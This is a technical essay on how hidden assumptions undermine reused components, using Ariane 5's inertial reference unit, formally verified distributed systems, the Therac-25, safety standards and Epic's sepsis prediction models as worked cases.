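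Many researchers treat a contract only as a conditional, so a component satisfies it trivially when its environment violates the assumption A. In contract-based design, the environment must also satisfy A, and the component is incompatible with the design if its environment can violate A. On this stricter reading, engineers would have had to reject or change the SRI for Ariane 5.

One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more than the other and guarantees at least as much. In symbols, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. For example, a scale accurate to half a kilogram up to 200 kg can replace the first scale anywhere.

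*Composition* combines the contracts of components that work together. Each component's guarantee can discharge part of the other's assumption, and whatever remains becomes an assumption of the pair. The usual formula for the joint assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ¬ means everything outside the set. Both assumptions must hold, except in behaviours that the two guarantees already rule out. (The formula requires each G to include everything outside its own A, which makes no difference to which components satisfy the contract.)

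The OBC, for example, steers correctly if it receives correct attitude data, and the SRI supplies correct data if BH stays within its limit. The OBC therefore steers correctly with the SRI's data if BH stays within that limit. No other equipment kept BH within the limit, so correct steering was guaranteed only on trajectories that did.

### The SRI's contract

The public record contains no contract or proof for the SRI, but it is easy to write down what one might have looked like. Leaving hardware failures aside:

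- A: while alignment runs, the launcher moves in such a way that BH fits into 16 bits.
- G: the SRI sends correct attitude data throughout the flight.

Let E₄ and E₅ be the sets of flights that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 can make. The Board found that BH could not reach its limit during alignment on Ariane 4, so E₄ ⊆ A. On a normal Ariane 5 flight, BH exceeds its limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, so E₅ ⊄ A.

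The contract does not refer to either rocket, so if it was true of the SRI in 1990, it was still true on 4 June 1996. The explosion is not a counterexample, because that flight lay outside A, where the guarantee does not apply. An engineer who asked whether the proof was still valid would have received the correct answer, yes, without learning whether the unit was safe to fly.

Checking the reuse condition requires a description of E₅ in the same terms as A. The trajectory data that the Board wanted included in specifications would have supplied one. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also lists R11, a recommendation to review the test coverage of existing equipment and extend it where necessary. In effect, this meant rechecking the reuse condition for units that had already been qualified.

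The contract also does not specify what the component does when A is false. The SRI stopped and sent diagnostic data, but a unit that kept sending correct attitude data would have satisfied the same contract. Benveniste and colleagues represent a component by a set of contracts, so the designers could have added another that assumed no limit on BH and guaranteed only that attitude data would continue, even if the alignment results were worthless. The real SRI did not satisfy that contract, but a unit that did would have kept sending attitude data after BH exceeded its assumed limit.

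### Three runs of an interval analysis

Static analysers are programs that can check some contracts automatically by examining code without running it. *Abstract interpretation* is a theory for building them. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, explains that the method replaces the exact set of possible executions with a larger set that is easier to calculate. The larger set includes every possible execution, so if no errors occur in it, none can occur when the program runs.

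The simplest version keeps only the lowest and highest value each variable can have. To add two such intervals, the analyser adds the lower ends and the upper ends, so [0, 3] + [2, 5] = [2, 8]. Here is a toy version of the alignment function:

```
BH := 0
once a second, for 40 seconds after lift-off:
    BH := BH + growth
    convert BH to a 16-bit integer
```

The value of "growth" depends on how the rocket flies. The ranges below are invented, but they match the earlier illustration in which BH grows in proportion to time. With the Ariane 4 range, BH lies in [0, 220] after one second, [0, 440] after two, and [0, 8,800] after 40 seconds.

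| Range given for growth | BH after 40 seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Any value | Alarm at the first conversion |
| 0 to 220 (Ariane 4) | 0 to 8,800 | Proof that no conversion overflows |
| 0 to 1,100 (Ariane 5) | 0 to 44,000 | Alarm at the 30th conversion, where BH may reach 33,000 |

The code is identical in all three runs. The proof in the middle row is valid, but an Ariane 5 engineer could learn nothing from it without the numbers in the left-hand column.

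The run without limits reproduces what the SRI's developers found by hand, that BH could overflow in principle. Bertrane and colleagues suggest that engineers who know nothing about an input can assume the full range its hardware register can hold, and that a well-designed program should handle every value in that range. If the toy program first replaced any value outside the 16-bit range with the nearest value inside it, even the run without limits would end in a proof. That proof would hold on any rocket because it would require no assumptions about the flight, but it would not show that BH was still meaningful.

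An alarm means only that the analyser cannot rule out an overflow. Suppose BH grew by 1,100 a second for 20 seconds and then stopped. It would never pass 22,000, but an analyser given only the range of growth per second, 0 to 1,100, would still calculate a maximum of 44,000. Someone would have to recognise this alarm as false or give the analyser more detail about the flight.

The 40-second limit is also an assumption. For a loop that might run forever, an analyser can use a shortcut called widening, which treats any bound that keeps growing as infinite. With widening and no time limit, even the Ariane 4 range would produce an alarm. The toy program is safe for 148 seconds at the Ariane 4 rate and 29 seconds at the Ariane 5 rate. The proof depends on how the rocket flies and how long the function runs, both of which mattered on Flight 501.

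Astrée, a real analyser for control software, needs much the same information. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes its use on C programs of up to 132,000 lines. Besides the code, Astrée takes a description of the program's environment, essentially ranges for some hardware registers and a maximum running time.

### Static analysis of Ariane and ATV software

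*Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, 2009) reports that the French institute INRIA built an abstract-interpretation tool called IABC around 1993, three years before Flight 501. The tool looked for errors such as overflow and division by zero. INRIA's work was later scaled up for Ariane 5's Ada programs, and a company called Polyspace turned it into a product. *Using Static Analysis in Space* (Lesens, 2010) cites a 1998 conference paper by Lacan, Deutsch and colleagues on the verification of Ariane 5's software. It also cites 2001 work by Bozga, Mounier and Lesens on model checking the flight program, which means exploring every state that a simplified model of the program can reach.

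Running IABC on the SRI before the launch would have helped only if someone had questioned the ranges. Given Ariane 4's ranges, it should have confirmed that the conversion was safe. Given no ranges, it would have raised an alarm about a conversion the developers had already considered and dismissed as a risk.

MathWorks' *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability* reports that the launcher company EADS used Polyspace on 100,000 lines of Ada, some of it from subcontractors. MathWorks sells the product and calls the analysis exhaustive. Bouissou and colleagues, several of whom were building competing tools, write that the tool provided "some good help", but that its users had to disable the check for floating-point overflow because it raised too many false alarms. The overflow on Flight 501 happened in a conversion to an integer, so disabling that check might not have hidden it. Still, an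 exhaustive analysis covers only the kinds of error it is set to check for.

The false alarms also ended a plan to use the tool on safety software for the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft. ESA then paid for a trial of two newer tools on a version of that software. One of them, Astrée, found several bugs, including an incorrect array access and an incorrect numerical protection. After the engineers added some protections and gave the tool facts to take as true, it reported no alarms. It analysed the 8,000-line control part in two and a half minutes on a laptop. The trial used C code that researchers had generated for experiments, while the flight version was in Ada, so the result is better evidence about the tool than about the spacecraft.

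In this trial, the tool could often prove that a protection was unnecessary, so engineers could omit it and save processor time. The SRI's developers had to decide by argument which of their seven variables to protect while meeting their workload target. Bouissou and colleagues also report that engineers can reuse the mathematical library and the tool's settings for similar software, but must define the acceptable inputs and the maximum running time again for each project.

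The other tool, Fluctuat, produced a proof that depends on such a range. For a filter that smooths acceleration measurements, it proved that the output stays within about ±14.08 when the inputs are between −10 and 10. A filter of this kind is essentially linear, so inputs five times as large could produce outputs of about ±70. If the next program stored the output in a variable that only had room for ±20, it would be safe with the original inputs but could overflow with the larger ones.

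A good record can hide this kind of dependence. Blanchet and colleagues developed Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false and refine the analyser until the alarms disappeared. This was a sensible way to improve a tool, since even a 5% rate of false alarms on a large program would take several person-years to check. But the presumption would have been dangerous if they had planned to move the program to a different machine, since an alarm about BH would have looked just as false on Ariane 4.

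### How much confidence carries over

If the proof is right and A holds, then G holds. So G can fail only if the proof is wrong or A is false, which gives

chance of losing G ≤ chance that the proof is wrong + chance that A is false

A proof can be wrong because it contains a mistake, a tool has a bug, or the code that flies is not the code in the proof. The formula holds even if the probability of these errors depends on whether A is true.

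Suppose the chance that the proof is wrong is one in a million and the chance that A is false is 5%. The bound is 0.000001 + 0.05 = 0.050001, or 5.0001%. Making the proof a thousand times more reliable would lower the bound to 5.0000001%, while reducing the chance that A is false from 5% to 1% would lower it to 1.0001%. Once the proof is reasonably good, nearly all the remaining effort should go into the assumption.

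This is an upper limit. If the component happens to work in four out of five cases where A is false, the real chance of losing G is about 1%. On Ariane 5 the limit was useless because the normal trajectory violated A, which made the sum at least 100%.

Small doubts can easily add up to the 5%. If A consists of 20 separate assumptions and each has a 0.25% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%, even though each assumption might look acceptable to the person responsible for it.

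What the 5% refers to also matters. If it is the chance of a strong wind on any given day, the chance of at least one violation in 20 independent flights is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it is the chance that the engineers have misunderstood the trajectory, there is a 5% chance that every flight violates A and a 95% chance that none does. A single realistic test can expose such a misunderstanding, as the simulation after Flight 501 did, but it would probably miss a violation caused by wind.

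### Conditions nobody named

Fischer and Snelting (1997) accepted Jézéquel and Meyer's view that the ultimate reason for the crash was the component's failure to state its assumptions. But people can state only the assumptions they have noticed. The behaviours in A and G are histories of variables the engineers chose. If they left out temperature, the proof applies only if temperature makes no difference. A later engineer can confirm that every line of A holds and still install the component somewhere too hot for it.

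The confidence bound does not solve this problem. It is still correct if "A is false" includes the failure of conditions that nobody listed, but then the estimate must include the chance of those failures. A team that reaches 5% by adding up its doubts about 20 named assumptions has left out the chance that an unlisted one is false.

The ATV software had a similar problem. Its navigation algorithm contained a numerical instability. Bouissou and colleagues report that the engineers found it only in the last stage of validation, because the computer on which they had validated the algorithm calculated with a different precision from the one on the spacecraft. A contract about sensor readings and flight paths could easily omit the processor's precision.

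An analyser cannot find an omission in the description it receives, and there may be nothing else to check the description against. Bertrane and colleagues note that when engineers generate a program from a model, they often treat the model as the specification, and "there is no specification of the specification".

### Bugs in formally verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence of how such proofs fail in practice. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, and programmers often get these protocols wrong. The researchers examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had used machine-checked proofs to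 show that the code implemented its protocol correctly.

The researchers searched for bugs for more than eight months. They read the code and documentation, checked whether each bug they found in one system also occurred in the others, and tested the programs with a tool that disturbed the network and file system, for example by duplicating network packets. They found 16 bugs. The table groups them by location and shows how each group relates to the confidence bound.

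| Where the bugs were | Number | Relation to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A was false |
| Verification tools | 3 | The proof could be wrong |
| Specification | 2 | G was weaker than users would expect |
| Protocol | 0 | The verified part did what the proof required |

(The paper's text mentions four bugs in the tools at one point but describes three.)

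Most of the shim-layer bugs were ordinary mistakes about the environment. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it failed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar was designed for a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold. The theorem was true, but the network did not meet its condition, just as Ariane 5's flight did not meet the condition in the SRI's contract.

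Three bugs in Verdi closely resemble the BH overflow. They appeared when one computer had been offline and had to catch up on the requests it had missed.

| Requests missed | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 200 | The update was too large for the receiver's buffer, and the receiver crashed |
| About 2,500 | The update was too large to send as one packet, and the sender stopped answering clients |
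| More than 500,000 | The sender ran out of a kind of working memory called the stack and crashed |

As with BH, a quantity grew with the circumstances until it reached a limit that the proof did not cover. The researchers found the last bug only after fixing the other two. It was in code that a tool had generated from the verified program, so the proof covered the failing function, but not how much stack memory it used. A contained no assumption about the stack, so checking the listed assumptions would not have revealed the problem.

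The tool bugs suggest that the chance of a proof being wrong may be higher than one in a million. IronFleet's package included incompatible libraries that made its prover crash. A separate tool misread the output after such a crash and reported that the program had passed, even if the program was incorrect. Neither fault was in the part of the verifier that does the mathematical reasoning.

The bound does not cover specification bugs, because it concerns the chance of losing G, not whether G is worth having. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug. The disagreement shows how easily someone who reuses a verified component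 can expect more than its specification includes.

The researchers also built tests for the parts around the proofs, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. For Verdi, they checked the verified code's assumptions directly by replacing that code with small test programs connected to the shim layer and testing whether the layer behaved as the code assumed.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the systems' code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. The absence of protocol bugs is still impressive, because the same researchers counted 12 in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were larger, had many more features and came from much larger teams.

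In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would set verified systems against systems checked by other techniques for the same money. The study does not make that comparison, so it cannot show that proofs are the best use of a limited budget. It does support the narrower conclusion that the proofs worked where they applied and that most failures came from the developers' assumptions about everything the proofs did not cover.

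Fonseca and colleagues also summarise an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the formally verified compiler CompCert. The study concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 study on a larger set of verified systems. The nearest recent evidence is Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which describes bugs in several programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. The design of these programs had a formal specification, but their code had no proof. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in finding such bugs. It concludes that the finished code is only as solid as the assumptions of the people, or the language models, that write it.

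## How far does a good record in one setting count in another?

The SRI had a record of successful flights before it was used on Ariane 5. Engineers use the term *proven-in-use argument* for the reasoning that a component needs less testing in a new setting because it has worked well for long enough in another. Such a record has an advantage over a proof because the component has met real conditions, including those nobody had thought to write down, but these are only the conditions of its old setting.

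### What the argument requires

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, argue that software can have a failure rate even though a program does not wear out and the same inputs in the same order always produce the same result. They attribute the randomness to the environment, which determines which input histories occur. A program handles most histories correctly and a few incorrectly. If the environment produces the bad ones rarely and unpredictably, the failures look random.

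The mathematics then becomes simple. Suppose a program contains many independent faults, each of which seldom triggers, and conditions do not change over time. The failures then approach a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, and the chance of no failure in time t is e^(−λt). Schäbe and Braband derive these conditions for using the model:

- The old environment is random, typical of the component's use, and similar to the new one.
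- The component stays the same. After a bug fix, it usually counts as a different component.
- Every failure is observable, and someone records it.
- Someone records all the time in use, including when units go out of service.

These are the ordinary requirements for a good statistical sample.

### What 58 flights could show

Schäbe and Braband apply their conditions to Ariane using 116 missions, the total for Ariane 4's whole career up to 2003. Half of those flights took place after the loss of Flight 501. By 4 June 1996, Ariane 4 had flown 58 times. Three of those launches had failed, one because of a blocked water line and two because of faults in the third stage. (The 57 successful launches that Furniss reported match the total for mid-July 1996, so they probably include two flights made after the accident.)

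If the chance of an SRI failure is p on each flight, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%, because any higher p would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Flights without an SRI failure | 3/n | Exact bound |
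|---|---|---|
| 29 (if only half of the 58 carried this SRI) | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| 58 (all Ariane 4 flights before Flight 501) | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 116 (all Ariane 4 flights) | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first row is included because some Ariane 4 flights may have carried a different unit. Lions refers to Ariane 4 flights "using the same type" of SRI, which suggests that others did not. *The Guidance System for Ariane* (1991) describes a platform that the company Ferranti had developed for military aircraft and satellite launchers. Its sensors were mounted on gimbals, pivoting frames that let them keep their orientation while the vehicle turned, whereas the SRI's sensors were fixed to the rocket. Neither source gives a count, so 58 is the most the SRI's record could have contained.

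Even on Ariane 4, the flights alone could not rule out an SRI failure rate of 5%. The predicted reliability of the whole Ariane 5 was 98%. To support a 2% failure rate for the SRI alone, the programme would have needed about 150 flights without an SRI failure, more than Ariane 4 ever made. The true rate may have been far lower, but the evidence for that had to come from analysis and tests.

The record looks even smaller when measured in hours. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and Schäbe and Braband cite 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure as the minimum for the lowest. By the same rule, this corresponds to a rate of 3/300,000, or one failure in 100,000 hours. Schäbe and Braband assume one hour per mission, so 58 flights come to 58 hours. The alignment function ran for only about 40 seconds of each flight, so its total running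 time in flight was under 40 minutes.

### Why the bound did not apply to Ariane 5

An *operational profile* is the range of situations a component meets in use, and how often it meets each. If situation i makes up a share sᵢ of all uses, and the component fails in that situation with probability fᵢ, then

failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

A record of use measures this sum only for the old shares. For the SRI, two kinds of flight are enough, those on which BH stays within its limit during alignment and those on which it does not. On Ariane 4, the first kind had a share of 100%, so the 58 flights gave a bound on f₁. No number of Ariane 4 flights could have given information about f₂, because the second kind had a share of zero. On a normal Ariane 5 flight, the second kind had a share of 100% and f₂ was 1, so a fault that had lain dormant for eight years was certain to trigger on the first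 flight.

When the two profiles partly overlap, the record keeps some of its value. Suppose a fraction q of the new uses are of a kind the component has never met, and the rest resemble the old ones. If b is the bound from the old record, then

new failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × b + q

If b is 5% and q is 10%, the bound is 14.5%. For Ariane 5, q was practically 100%, so the bound was 100% and ruled nothing out. Like the contract condition for reuse, the calculation needs a description of the new setting.

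The record was still useful evidence for the parts of the SRI whose job had changed less. The sensors and the attitude calculation worked on Flight 501 until the processor shut down. An engineer could therefore have divided the record by function and checked whether Ariane 5 would place new demands on each one.

Schäbe and Braband write that the programme reduced its testing "as a result of a qualitative proven-in-use argument". The Board warned against relying on previous use but did not describe an explicit argument of that kind. The reasons the Board recorded for leaving the SRI out of the system tests refer to the unit's equipment tests, not its flights. But previous use probably made it easier to accept that the unit was already qualified.

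### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, De Florio's example of all three of his syndromes, was a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 of the machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government agency files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

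A single programmer developed the Therac-25's software over several years from the software for an older machine, the Therac-6, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20. The computer was mainly a convenience on both older machines, because their hardware could work without it and had its own safety circuits and interlocks. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

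One of the faults depended on how fast the operator typed. After the operator entered the beam type and energy, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. In that time, an operator who noticed a mistake could move back up the screen, change X-rays to electrons, and return to the bottom line. One part of the program then positioned the equipment for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The program seems not to have checked that the two agreed.

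The Therac-20 had the same fault. After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated a problem that had recurred since the centre acquired its Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger experimented and found that the blown fuses were associated with certain ways of editing the treatment data. The students' unusual edits triggered the fault, and the protective circuits kept the beam off.

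The Therac-20 therefore had a worse record than anyone realised. Its software had failed repeatedly, but the users saw an electrical problem, so nobody could count the failures against the program. The students also show how much an operational profile matters, since the same machine and software failed three times a week or not at all, depending on who was using it.

The Therac-25's operational profile could change even if the machine stayed in the same hospital, because operators type faster as they gain experience. The physicist at the hospital in Tyler, Texas, where two of the overdoses occurred, had to practise before he could reproduce the fault at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist explained how quickly he had to type, so slow, careful testing would have missed it.

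AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that simulator tests and field use had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. Without justification, it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. If that figure is per treatment, supporting it from experience alone would take about 300 billion treatments without a failure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. That much use without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 900 hours.

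Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments by the day before the first accident. They count each treatment as an hour, which still leaves the total far short of the 300,000 hours required for the lowest safety level. This is generous to AECL, because Schäbe and Braband assume 20 patients a day, which would mean a 20-hour day. With eight-hour days, the total would be about 20,000 hours. They doubt that the other conditions held, but assume so for the sake of the example. Failures were certainly poorly reported. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that there had been no other incidents, although a Canadian clinic had notified it of an overdose in July 1985.

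### Two ways to have a clean record

A fault does harm only if something triggers it and nothing stops the consequences, so

chance of harm = chance that the fault triggers × chance of harm if it does

| | Chance that the fault triggers | Chance of harm if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 4 | Practically zero | High, presumably |
| Ariane 5 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| Therac-20 | Low, but higher with new students | Practically zero |
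| Therac-25 | Low, but higher with fast typists | High |

On both older systems, the chance that a software fault would trigger multiplied by the chance that it would then cause harm was close to zero, for reasons outside the software. Ariane 4's trajectory kept its fault from triggering, and the Therac-20's circuits kept its fault from hurting anyone. An accident record cannot distinguish between these situations because it measures only the product of the two chances.

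The difference affects what an engineer could have found beforehand. The Therac-20 had blown fuses, and an engineer could have investigated why. Ariane 4 had no failures to investigate, so an engineer would have had to ask how close BH came to its limit. In the new setting, however, the SRI's fault was easier to find. One realistic simulation would have exposed it, whereas some Therac-25s had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, before the first known overdose. A trial period in the new setting therefore protects well against a fault like the SRI's but poorly against one like the Therac-25's.

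The Therac-25 had a second fault, an overflow. As Schäbe and Braband explain, the program set a warning flag by adding one to a variable instead of giving it a fixed value. When the variable occasionally overflowed and returned to zero, as an eight-bit counter does at every 256th step, the program skipped its safety checks. The SRI shut down after an overflow, while the Therac-25 kept running, and people were hurt. How a program should respond to an overflow depends on what the number is used for.

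### Rules for reuse in cars, aircraft and space

In ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, a *safety element out of context* is a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier has to assume what the vehicle will require and design to those assumptions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier's deliverables include the assumed conditions of use (such as timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle), the assumed electrical and physical environment, and evidence that the part meets its safety requirements under those assumptions. A safety manual gives the vehicle maker the constraints on the part's use and the work that remains.

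The vehicle maker must follow the manual and check that each assumption is true of the actual vehicle. If one is false, the part or the vehicle has to change, or the maker has to choose another part. *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, a conference paper with contributors from the carmaker Stellantis and the University of York, finds that the standard lacks a systematic process for implementing such parts.

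The SRI would not quite have fitted this category, because its developers knew which rocket they were designing for. A supplier who has to make assumptions about the vehicle has an obvious reason to write them down. The SRI's developers had less reason to do so because they could take Ariane 4 for granted. This may be why a part built for a known setting can be harder to reuse elsewhere than one built without a particular setting in mind.

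ISO 26262 also allows proven-in-use arguments. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* lists them among four routes to reusable software, but rates only one route, developing software specifically for reuse, as meeting all the requirements the article sets out. The article features a product developed that way, so it is not a neutral source.

For aircraft, the US regulator's guidance is FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the FAA still listed as active in January 2026. It works through the objectives of DO-178B, a standard for airborne software. For each objective, the developer of the component must state:

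- whether the component satisfies it fully, partly or not at all;
- what the developer assumes about how others will use the component;
- what evidence supports the claim;
- what the company that installs the component still has to do.

The developer must also supply a list of known problems and an analysis of any behaviour that could harm the rest of the system. For the SRI, this analysis should have covered how it shut down after any exception and put diagnostic data on the databus.

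The installing company, which the guidance calls the integrator, gets no credit for an objective if it does not meet the assumptions behind that objective. It may have to check the developer's claims, and it repeats work such as timing analysis, memory analysis and robustness tests with the component on its own computer. These tests can expose a mistaken assumption that the developer never listed. If a component is unchanged and stays within the limits of its acceptance letter, the FAA can let a later project reuse it without reviewing the data again. But the FAA warns that acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next, and any new concern about safety or performance can reopen the review. The guidance is voluntary, and its "must" statements apply only to companies that choose this method.

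European space projects follow the standards of ECSS, a body formed by ESA, national space agencies and industry. The current edition of its software standard, *Software product assurance* (2025), applies to launchers as well as spacecraft. A separate ECSS handbook, *Reuse of existing software* (2011), recommends steps for reusing software, and most of them fall to the project that wants to reuse it. That project identifies its requirements, looks for gaps between them and the existing software, and records the case in a Software Reuse File. After selecting the software, it inspects what arrives and adapts it where necessary. The handbook also offers techniques for completing the qualification of old software for a particular project, which treats the earlier qualification as a starting point. The supplier mainly contributes information, and if the original developers cannot provide it, the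 project has to find another way to fill the gap.

### The case against rewriting

None of this means that every new system needs new software. The worry behind the commonality decision, that changes bring new faults, applies even more strongly to a rewrite. A new program has no flights, so n is zero and the statistics give no bound, while the faults in an old program have at least had many chances to appear.

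Leveson and Turner, by contrast, conclude that it is naive to assume software is safe because it has been used extensively, since safety is a quality of the whole system and not of the software. They think that rewriting everything to get a clean and simple design "may be safer in many cases". They give no figures comparing rewritten with reused software, and "many cases" allows that reuse may be safer in others. Their argument is strongest when old code is made to do a job it was not designed for, as on the Therac-25.

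Rewriting software also does not remove a wrong assumption if the programmers work from the old requirements. If the SRI's developers did that for Ariane 5, as O'Halloran recalled, the project risked new faults and still kept the old limit on BH. A rewrite helps with this problem only if someone first describes the new setting, and the project could also use that description to check the old program.

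Engineers can make smaller changes than a rewrite, as they did when they repaired the SRI after Flight 501. After the Therac-25 accidents, AECL recalled the machines and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Such safeguards protect against undiscovered faults in both old and new programs, provided they are independent of the software. Thirty years later, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

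## What hidden assumptions does a reused AI component carry?

The limit on BH came from the 16 bits that the SRI's developers had set aside for it. A trained model has no line of code that sets a limit like this. Its behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a computer adjusted to fit a large set of examples, and no developer decides which inputs that fit covers. The closest thing the model has to a limit is the examples it learned from and whatever conditions stayed the same while its developers trained and tested it.

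Some things stay the same for so long that nobody writes them down. The table pairs each with its nearest counterpart on Ariane 5.

| Assumption | What can make it false | Counterpart on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs resemble the training data | A hospital with different patients | The new trajectory |
| Readings or prompts arrive in the same form | A laboratory that returns blood tests later | The constant that scaled BH to fit 16 bits |
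| The model has the same tools and permissions | A chat model gets a web browser | The OBC, which turned the SRI's output into nozzle movements |
| People check the output before it has effects | The model works alone for hours | None, since nobody could have stepped in within two seconds |
| Nothing the model does can reach live systems | A test machine has an internet connection | The stationary launch pad |
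| The model is the one that passed the tests | An update or further training | The SRI software, which the project tried not to change |

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The operational profile formula gives the failure rate as s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, and a shift can change the shares s or the failure rates f. If a hospital's patients are older than those in the training data, the shares change, and comparing ages could reveal this. But suppose its doctors order a certain blood test only when they are already worried, so a missing result means something different from what it meant in the training data. The failure rates then change for patients whose data look the same, and checking the inputs alone will not reveal the change.

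### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals offer unusually good evidence about the hidden assumptions in reused AI components, because they eventually find out which patients fell ill. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives.

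The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis.

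Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and had set the start of each case at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that somebody had already recognised, although a hospital most needs an alert before a clinician has noticed. This hidden assumption resembles the alignment function's assumption that the rocket was standing still. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

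Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Both the hospital and the definition of sepsis changed between the two figures, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 is weak evidence about the effect of either change alone.

The variation between hospitals is better evidence of distribution shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of this model, covering 11 sites, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The researchers presumably defined sepsis the same way at all nine, so differing definitions cannot explain that range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an even wider range across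 published validations, from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Not every model lost accuracy when it moved. Epic's index for identifying patients who are about to get worse averaged 0.79 in outside studies, against 0.80 in Epic's own. Its end-of-life index fell further, from 0.89 in Epic's own figures to 0.82 among 215,731 older adults, 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer, and 0.71 among cancer inpatients, in three validations from 2025 that Patel and colleagues collected. Part of that drop may have little to do with the model, because patients who are all seriously ill are harder to rank than a mixture of healthy and dying people.

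### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that hospitals can *fine-tune*, or train further on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
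|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

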